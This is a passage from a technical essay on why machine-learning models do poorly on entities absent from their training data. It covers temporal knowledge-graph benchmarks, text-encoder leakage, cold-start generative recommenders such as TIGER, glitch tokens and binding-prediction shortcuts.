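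This probably makes new answers harder to predict. The catalogue also makes them easier, because researchers compile it from the data, so every listed entity that has no facts yet is certain to appear before the data end. A real list of people and organisations that might enter the news would be much longer, and most of them would never enter it. If the list grew from 1,301 newcomers to 100,000, the best expected reciprocal rank for a model that can't tell the newcomers apart would fall from 0.006 to 0.00012.

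Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared INSPIRE with a control that adds a fixed bonus to every candidate without facts. On questions about new entities, INSPIRE's MRR was 18% to 40% higher than the control's. But the right answers to those questions are known entities, so the bonus could only hurt the control. On a subset of ICEWS18 questions whose answers are new entities, INSPIRE scored 0.0131 and the control 0.0065, both very low.

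The day's questions can also reveal information about the answers. INSPIRE receives all the questions for one date and direction together, and it updates the vectors of the entities that those questions are about before ranking answers. Suppose the Japanese newspaper makes a statement to Takata, and Takata makes a statement of its own on the same day. The question about Takata's statement shows that Takata is active that day, which the model could use when it answers the question about the newspaper. A real forecaster wouldn't have this list of questions. No one has measured how much the list helps the model.

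None of these benchmarks tests an entity that is missing from the catalogue. A fixed catalogue is reasonable for some applications, such as recommendation systems, because a shop lists a product, with its description, before anyone buys it. But in January 2014 nobody had a list of everyone who would enter political news by December.

### What a text encoder may have read

BERT dates from 2018 and was trained partly on Wikipedia. Takata "emerges" in the ICEWS14 data in November 2014, but BERT's training text may cover the recalls of the company's airbags and the US government's dealings with it. If so, TransFIR is predicting an event with an encoder trained on text written after the event.

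Much of what BERT learned about Takata is fair to use. The company was founded in 1933, and anyone in 2014 could have looked up what it made. Only information from after the date of the question gives an unfair advantage, but the encoder's vector mixes it with the earlier information.

Little evidence suggests that such leakage explains TransFIR's results. Qwen3-Embedding, the newest of the four encoders, could have been trained on the most text about 2014, but it was the least accurate on ICEWS14. BERT's later date didn't help with Bala Ngilari either. These are weak tests, though, because encoders differ in many other ways.

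The risk is greater with large language models, which can recall specific events. Some researchers hide the dates in the data, but *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model* (2025) points out that a model can still recognise the names and event types. The paper instead uses POLECAT, a successor to ICEWS that was first released in April 2023. The paper gives July 2023 as the end of the training data for its language model, Llama 2, so the test events must be later than that to rule out leakage.

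*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reproduce real ignorance. A model can leave later events out of its written reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them.

### Tests that hide the names

Another approach is to change the entities' names but not the graph, as Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) did in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?* In one version they shuffled the names, so the entity with France's links might be called "Government of Mexico". In another they replaced the names with random strings. In both, they made the same changes inside the descriptions, which still gave the right relationships under the new names. In a third version they replaced the descriptions with random strings too. A model that only recalls facts about France should fail in all three,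 while one that reasons from the descriptions should fail only in the last.

Four text-based models were each tested with pretrained weights and with random ones. Pretraining taught the models something useful for inferring links, but most of their advantage came from the text about the entities and relations. Without pretrained information, the models were about as accurate as TransE or worse. However, the entities all had training facts, so the results show how much the models depend on text rather than how well they handle new entities.

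Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, gave a language model a list of past facts and asked it to predict the next one, without any training on the graph. Replacing names with numbers changed how often the model ranked the right answer first by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. On ICEWS14, GPT-NeoX ranked the right answer first for 32.4% of questions using only numbers, close to the best trained model's 33.2%.

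One model, GPT-3.5-turbo, did benefit from names, answering 18.58% of the ICEWS14 questions correctly with names and 16.15% with numbers in their place. The difference could come from the meaning of the names or from the model's memory of the events, and this test can't separate the two.

The method also leaves out the hardest cases, because the answer has to be in the list of past facts. An emerging entity can't be the answer, and a question about one has no history to list. When Zhao and colleagues ran the method on questions involving emerging entities in ICEWS14, its MRR was 0.0252. Numbers can replace names when there is a history to copy patterns from, but for an emerging entity the name may be all the model has.

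*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces entity names in the pretraining text with placeholders for their types. This could produce an encoder that understands ordinary words but has read little about particular people. However, the replacement misses 10% to 13% of mentions, and the missed mentions are more likely to be rare names. This makes the method less suitable for testing emerging entities, many of which have rare names.

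In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) avoid leakage by using TLogic to generate 4,200 plausible facts for 2026 and a language model to describe them in sentences. A system that extracts facts from text did worse on these sentences than on text about known facts. The dataset would be a poor test of link prediction, because the answers counted as correct are TLogic's own predictions and the facts connect entities already in the graph.

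### How reliable the reported figures are

The main differences between models are too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. ICEWS14 has about 2,600 emerging questions. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so if the questions were independent, the standard error of INSPIRE's MRR of 0.2264 would be at most

√(0.2264 × 0.7736 ÷ 2,600) ≈ 0.008

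Its lead over AdaTKG, the next best model, is 0.058. Each fact yields two questions, so the questions aren't fully independent, but that wouldn't explain the lead.

This calculation doesn't account for random variation between training runs. TransFIR's scores are averages over three random seeds, but INSPIRE's come from only one, so small differences between versions of INSPIRE could easily change with retraining.

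Scores for questions in which both entities are new are much less reliable. ICEWS05-15 has only 86 of these, and INSPIRE's second stage lowered the MRR on them from 0.1415 to 0.1094. The standard error could be as large as 0.034, so the drop may be due to chance. GDELT has only two such questions, which are a single fact asked in both directions, and that is too little data to compare models. INSPIRE's MRR on them is 0.000134, which puts the right answers near the bottom of a list of 7,691.

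A few published figures can't be right. Zhao and colleagues report that PPT, a model based on language-model prompts, had the right answer in its top three for 10.62% of the ICEWS14 questions but had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.0093. Each of those questions adds at least ⅓ to the sum of reciprocal ranks, so they alone would make the MRR at least 0.035. On ICEWS18, another model, ECEformer, is reported to have had the right answer in its top three more often than in its top ten. Zhang, Gao and colleagues repeat both sets of figures in their comparison.

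The two papers give the same number of facts for GDELT, but one lists 2,976 time steps and the other 2,751. Zhao and colleagues' abstract also gives a larger share of emerging entities than their own counts do. These discrepancies don't affect which model ranked first, but anyone who quotes the figures should check them against the released data.

### What a sounder test would look like

A better test would build the catalogue as time passes. On each date, the model would receive the entities already in the graph and a long list of others that might appear, most of which never do. It could also answer "someone not on the list", so the test covers entities nobody had listed. The model would answer each question without seeing the day's other questions.

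Any text about an entity should date from before the question, and so should the encoder's training data. With a recent language model, that means testing on very recent events. An older encoder allows a longer test period, but may encode descriptions less well.

Researchers could then ask each question three times, using the real name, the name of a similar entity, and a random string. They could replace a Nigerian politician's name with that of another Nigerian politician, which would keep the role and country plausible but remove anything the encoder had learned about the original person. If accuracy fell only with the random string, the model would be relying on general clues such as role and country. If it also fell with the swapped name, the model would be using information about the individual, and the researchers would have to check whether that information was available at the time.

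Results should include the type rules, PageRank and the fixed bonus for unseen candidates as baselines. They need almost no compute, and a new model that can't beat them on questions with new answers probably hasn't learned much about new entities.

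## Whether the failure is peculiar to graphs

Outside knowledge graphs, several kinds of model that have no lookup table with a row for each entity still do badly on whatever their training data lacked. This suggests that lookup tables are not the whole problem. If they were, a model without one should cope with new things as long as it had a decent description of them.

### New products in a recommender

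A shop's purchase records are themselves a graph, with customers and products as entities and "bought" as the only relation. It has its own version of the problem, which recommendation researchers call cold start. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, learns a vector p for each customer and a vector q for each product, and predicts a rating as p · q. (This is DistMult with a relation vector of all ones.) Training minimises

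sum over recorded ratings of (rating − p · q)² + λ × (total squared length of all vectors)

where λ is a small positive number that discourages long vectors. If nobody has rated a product, its q appears only in the second part, which is smallest when q is zero. The best solution therefore gives every new product the same vector and a predicted rating of zero for every customer.

The first rating helps, but only for some customers. Suppose λ is 1 and a customer with the vector (1, 2) gives a new film a 4. With the customers' vectors held fixed, the best vector for the film is (1, 2) × 4 ÷ (5 + 1), or (0.67, 1.33). The predicted rating is now 3.33 for that customer but still zero for a customer with the vector (2, −1).

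Since this is a lookup table on a graph, it adds little to the argument. Generative recommenders are a better test because they have no separate vector for each product. The best known is TIGER. A text encoder turns a product's description into a vector. TIGER finds the closest of 256 standard vectors, subtracts it, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second set of 256, and repeats this with a third set. The index numbers of the three chosen vectors are the product's codes, and a fourth code separates products that share all three. A transformer reads the codes of a customer's past purchases and predicts the codes of the next purchase, one after another.

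Two board games might share their first two codes and differ in the third. Three codes allow about 16.8 million (256³) combinations, so a new product can have codes as soon as the shop lists it. The model should be able to recommend it by combining familiar codes in a new way.

In practice it almost never does. Yang, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation*, compared TIGER with dense retrieval, which computes a vector for the customer's next purchase and looks for the products with the most similar vectors. They also built a hybrid, LIGER. These are the shares of questions with the right product in the top ten:

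| Dataset | TIGER, known products | TIGER, new products | LIGER, known products | LIGER, new products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.060 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.101 |
| Amazon Sports | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.058 |
| Amazon Toys | 0.058 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.131 |
| Steam (video games) | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.015 |

TIGER uses beam search to find likely sequences of codes, keeping only the most probable partial sequences at each step. When the right answer was a new product, its probability was always below that of the last product on the list, even when the list had 80 products.

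Giving TIGER the products' text vectors as an extra input didn't help. Dense retrieval could find some new products even when it used TIGER's codes as inputs, so the codes didn't cause the failure. Yang and colleagues attribute it to how TIGER generates its answers. They caution that their datasets are small and that generative methods have beaten dense retrieval in some industrial systems.

The softmax gradient is a likely explanation. Suppose that in the training data, codes 5 and 12 are always followed by one of a few third codes, never 77, and that a new board game has the codes 5, 12 and 77. Each time the model trains on a product that starts with 5 and 12, code 77 is a wrong answer, so training lowers its probability after those two codes. This makes the new game's sequence less likely, even though the model has no row for the game itself. If the model gives the first two codes probabilities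 of 0.3 and 0.2, a known game whose third code has a probability of 0.9 gets 0.054 overall. If code 77 has a probability of 0.001, the new game gets 0.00006.

### Familiar codes in unfamiliar orders

*Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more closely by splitting seven datasets by date, so that the new products first appeared after the training period. The usual split holds out each customer's last purchase for testing, but other customers may have bought the same product earlier.

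Every code of every new item in WeiboDaily, one of the seven datasets, had appeared in training, but TIGER's Recall@20 on those items (the share of correct answers it placed in its top twenty) was only 0.0009. It was 0.014 on the few new items whose first three codes had appeared together in training.

They then gave TIGER the first one or two correct codes and let it complete the rest. These are the shares of WeiboDaily items that it completed correctly:

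| Codes supplied | Known items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.00003 |
| First | 0.473 | 0.0005 |
| First two | 0.751 | 0.015 |

Two correct codes did not solve most of TIGER's problem, which suggests that it had trouble with more than finding the right general type of item. *GenRecEdit* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on Amazon data, where models were often right about a new product's first code but became less reliable with each further one.

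Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, reran eight models on three datasets. The results depended mostly on what the model had to write out to name a product:

| Identifier | Toys, known | Toys, new | MicroLens, known | MicroLens, new | Steam, known | Steam, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.0522 | 0 | 0.0511 | 0 | 0.0413 | 0 |
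| Shared codes (TIGER) | 0.0652 | 0.0034 | 0.0716 | 0.0043 | 0.0723 | 0.0038 |
| Title | 0.0416 | 0.0312 | 0.0467 | 0.0121 | 0.0476 | 0.0214 |

The scores are again the share of cases in which the right answer ranked in the top ten. Titles did far better on new products and worse on known ones. The Toys figures for new products are uncertain because that dataset has only 48 of them, but MicroLens (short videos) has 730 new items and Steam has 635.

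A larger language model inside TIGER improved its results slightly but left most of the gap. Reinforcement learning after the main training lowered TIGER's score on new Toys products from 0.0034 to 0.0031. Reducing the number of options for each code from 256 to 32 doubled that score from 0.0034 to 0.0068, but lowered the score on known products from 0.0652 to 0.0601.

New customers were much less of a problem. On Toys, TIGER's score fell from 0.0654 for known customers to 0.0468 for new ones. This resembles the difference between new query entities and new answer entities in graphs, though each new customer came with one to ten past purchases, an advantage that emerging entities lack.

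### What helps with new products

The most direct remedy is to score new products instead of relying on the model to generate them. LIGER generates 20 candidates, adds every new product to the list, and ranks them all by how well their text vectors match its prediction. New products skip the generating step, which is one reason LIGER can do better on them than on known ones. The approach is practical only while there are few new products.

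Peng and colleagues kept TIGER's encoder, which reads the purchase history, but replaced the generation of item codes with a scorer. On Amazon Sports, the share of test cases with at least one correct new product in the top twenty rose from 0.0002 to 0.0139. The encoder could evidently support some useful predictions about new products, but code generation had almost entirely blocked them. On WeiboDaily, however, the scorer reduced the same measure for known items from 0.76 to 0.33.

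*Inductive Generative Recommendation via Retrieval-based Speculation* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecGR, in which a second model proposes products, including new ones. The generative model accepts a proposal if the average log-probability of its codes is high enough. For new products, SpecGR leaves the last code out of the average, because that code exists only to break ties and has no meaning to predict. On Amazon's video games, a version called SpecGR++ had the right new product in its top fifty for 3.2% of questions, compared with 0.1% when the last code was counted. *Purely Semantic Indexing for LLM-based Generative Recommendation and Retrieval* (2025) removes the tie-breaking code from the identifiers, which also improved results on products absent from training.

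Shen and colleagues instead change the trained model. For each new product, their method, GenRecEdit, finds similar known products and borrows the purchases customers made before buying them. It then changes the network's weights so that these borrowed histories lead to the new product's codes, while disturbing the responses to known products as little as possible. Each code position has its own change, and only the one required is switched on. When all the changes were active at once, accuracy fell almost to zero.

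They compared several remedies on Amazon's phones and accessories, using the ranking measure NDCG@10:

| Method | New products | Known products | Change on known products |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.0014 | 0.0108 | |
| Retraining with borrowed histories | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | −25.9% |
| Further training on borrowed histories only | 0.0041 | 0.0014 | −87.0% |
| SpecGR | 0.0018 | 0.0067 | −38.0% |
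| GenRecEdit | 0.0052 | 0.0101 | −6.5% |

GenRecEdit also took less than a tenth as long as retraining. Real purchase histories worked considerably better than borrowed ones, so GenRecEdit doesn't replace actual data about the product.

All these difficulties arise when a model has to output the codes. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) describes ranking systems at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that use shared codes only as inputs. In those systems, the codes improved results on new items.

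New products in TIGER are only partly comparable to emerging entities. TIGER fails to use relevant information about a new product, whose codes summarise its description, whereas a graph model with no names or facts for an emerging entity has no information to use. TIGER's cold-start failure also occurs without any collapse of product vectors, because TIGER has none. However, Fan and colleagues found that recommenders with lookup tables do push the vectors of rarely bought items into a narrow cone.

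### Tokens that training left out

Developers usually choose a language model's vocabulary of tokens before training, often using text other than the training data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the training data. These tokens, called glitch tokens, can trigger strange output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use a language model's weights to find tokens that it never or rarely saw in training. Training pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in much the same direction, as it does with entities that are never the answer. The method averages the output vectors of a few tokens known to be unused, then looks for others that point the same way. If the model has a separate table of input vectors, those of unused tokens get no updates except weight decay, so they stay short or shrink towards zero. In these models, Land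 and Bartolo look for short input vectors.

They then check the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
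| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but was trained on different text. It has three times as many confirmed problem tokens as GPT-2, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not one of GPT-2's. OLMo and GPT-NeoX also share a tokeniser. Its developers built it from GPT-NeoX's training text, and GPT-NeoX has only ten confirmed problem tokens. Whether a token causes problems depends on how well the vocabulary matches the training data, much as an entity is "new" only relative to a particular training set.

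Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on 49,575 OLMo tokens to find out how many tokens the 2% limit misses. The test confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2%. Because OLMo's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred, and the counts closely matched the estimates from the weights.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and they tested the full vocabularies of ten open models. In Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 of 248,320 tokens (11.86%) failed at least one of three tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17.17% did. The tests were repeating a token, spelling it and counting its letters. A model can fail to count the letters of a word that appeared very often in its training data, so these figures don't mean that glitch tokens have become far more common since 2024.

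*MUTANT* (2025) used Land and Bartolo's method to compare two tokenisers on small Llama models. The tokeniser that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens left far fewer tokens under-trained than the one that kept adding pieces of words.

Tang and colleagues' program replaces each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and it fixed 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the model. For example, the model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a fort-building game, but given "fort awesome" it correctly described a library of icons. This remedy doesn't carry over directly to entities, because a token left out of training still has a spelling made of familiar parts, while the row for Takata has no parts and only the company's name or description could be used instead.

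Work on rare tokens suggests that the information in token vectors matters more than their spread. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tried two repairs on the older models BART and RoBERTa. The first removed the directions that most token vectors share, which spread the vectors more evenly but did not improve BART's summaries of news articles and patents. The second rebuilt the vectors of rare tokens from dictionary definitions, which improved performance on a range of tasks. In RoBERTa, the definitions raised the isotropy score, a measure of how evenly the vectors are spread, only from 0.504 to 0.519, while removing the shared directions raised it to 0.624.

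### Molecules that appear often

Drug researchers train models to predict whether a small molecule will bind to a protein. These models take both structures as input, so they can process molecules absent from their training data. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, found that leading models made little use of the structures and relied instead on how often each protein and molecule was recorded as binding or not binding in the training data. The models did worse on new molecules and proteins.

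A model can do well on familiar molecules by learning how often each one binds. Suppose a database has 20 records for one molecule, and 19 of them are positive. A model that always predicts "binds" for that molecule, whatever the protein, is right on 95% of those records. If the test pairs the same molecule with other proteins from the database, the model will probably still score well. This shortcut gives no answer for a molecule with no records, and the model may have learned little chemistry to use instead.

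AI-Bind tries to prevent this in two ways. It chooses training pairs so that how often a molecule appears is less predictive of whether it binds, and it represents molecules and proteins with models pretrained on large collections of structures without binding data.

In *Predicting Affinity Through Homology (PATH)*, Long and Donald (2025) present PATH⁺, which predicts how strongly a molecule binds to its target from geometric features of both structures. They report similar or better accuracy than existing methods, and better generalisation across independent datasets. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test the frequency shortcut, because a new dataset can contain familiar molecules.

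The binding records form a graph, and the shortcut is close to the relaxed baseline of Gastinger and colleagues, which ranks answers by how often they have occurred. But this failure has a different cause from the one in LogCL. Two new molecules have different structures, so they are never interchangeable as the Mexican candidate and Takata are. The necessary information may well be in the input, but training gave the model an easier way to score well without using it.

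### Drifting towards a constant guess

Photographs are a different case again, because a blurred picture of a cat contains no new symbol. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) argues that as inputs like this move further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, which is close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. Many researchers expect the predictions to be erratic and overconfident instead.

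If 70% of the training photographs are of cats and 30% are of dogs, the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. As the photographs get blurrier, the model's output should move towards those numbers.

The proposed mechanism has to do with how strongly a network responds. Its layers learn to pick out patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. If five layers each pass on half as much as they would for a familiar input, only 1/32 of the usual signal is left. The constants that a network adds at each layer, called biases, don't depend on the input and come to dominate the result. In the last layer,

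scores = W × (signal) + b

so when the signal is near zero, the scores are close to b. Training tends to give b values that suit the overall frequencies.

The drift is only a tendency, because the signal does not always shrink, and networks still make overconfident mistakes. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every score by 10. If the scores were 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of cat would rise from 0.73 to 0.99995. Inputs designed to fool a network can also produce a strong signal.

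For graphs, the idea has different consequences depending on whether a new entity is in the question or is the answer. In the six-entity graph, the second entity in a "negotiates with" fact is Canada twice and Germany once, so the best constant guess about whom a new entity negotiates with gives Canada a probability of 2/3, which is reasonable. But if the new entity is the answer, the best constant guess gives it a probability of zero, because it was never an answer in training. A model that falls back on constant guesses should therefore do better when the new entity is in the question, and all three models that Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared did so on the ICEWS datasets.

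However, a model can fall back on the constant guess only if it can express it. If the newcomer's vector in DistMult shrinks to zero, all six candidates score zero and get a probability of 1/6 each, because plain DistMult has no bias term that would favour Canada. Graphs also differ from images because entity numbers are arbitrary. A photograph can be slightly or badly blurred, but an entity number gives no measure of distance from the training data, so predictions can't change gradually with that distance. A text encoder changes this, because a new name can be more or less like the names in the training data.

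### One cause or several

The argument for a common cause is that a model learns to reproduce the answers that occurred in training, and nothing in its loss makes it allow for answers that didn't. The effects look different in each field, but in each the model falls back on what was frequent. Unused tokens all move the same way, TIGER completes codes with familiar endings, and binding models favour molecules with many positive records.

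On this account, a model that has no entity table and computes every vector from a description should still rank new answers too low if it trained only on questions with known answers. TIGER, which has no row for any product, supports this prediction. So do the results of Shen and colleagues, who counted how often new products appeared in the recommendations, right or wrong, and found that the models rarely generated any. If missing information were the only problem, the lists should contain many new products, but the wrong ones.

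The argument for separate causes is that the remedies have little in common. Respelling fixes most glitch tokens, but has no equivalent for an entity without a name. Choosing training pairs differently addresses the frequency shortcut in drug data, but wouldn't give a model any information about Takata. Scoring candidates instead of generating them helped TIGER, but LogCL already scores the whole catalogue, so that change isn't available to it.

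On this account, a model with no entity table should fail only where some specific obstacle remains. The best evidence for this is ULTRA, which has no entity table and beat models trained on the test graphs, even though those graphs were full of entities new to it. ULTRA could use facts about those entities, and their being new did not by itself prevent good predictions, so it can't be a general rule that learned models fail on whatever they haven't seen.

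Both accounts predict failure on emerging entities that have no facts and no description, because any model without an entity table has to treat those entities as interchangeable. A test that distinguishes the two accounts needs new entities with good descriptions.

In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' study, a model that used titles as identifiers scored 0.0467 on MicroLens for known videos and 0.0121 for new ones. A large gap therefore remained even though the model could read the new videos' titles. Part of the gap may come from a bias toward known answers. But titles give little information about the videos, and the new videos may have been harder to predict anyway.

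The evidence best fits both accounts being partly true. Training against known answers seems to put new ones at a disadvantage in several kinds of model, with or without a table. The harm depends on whether the model has useful information about the new entity and whether its method of answering lets it use that information. For text-based graph models, one could measure this disadvantage separately by repeating Shen and colleagues' count of how often new entities reach the top ten, whether or not they are correct.
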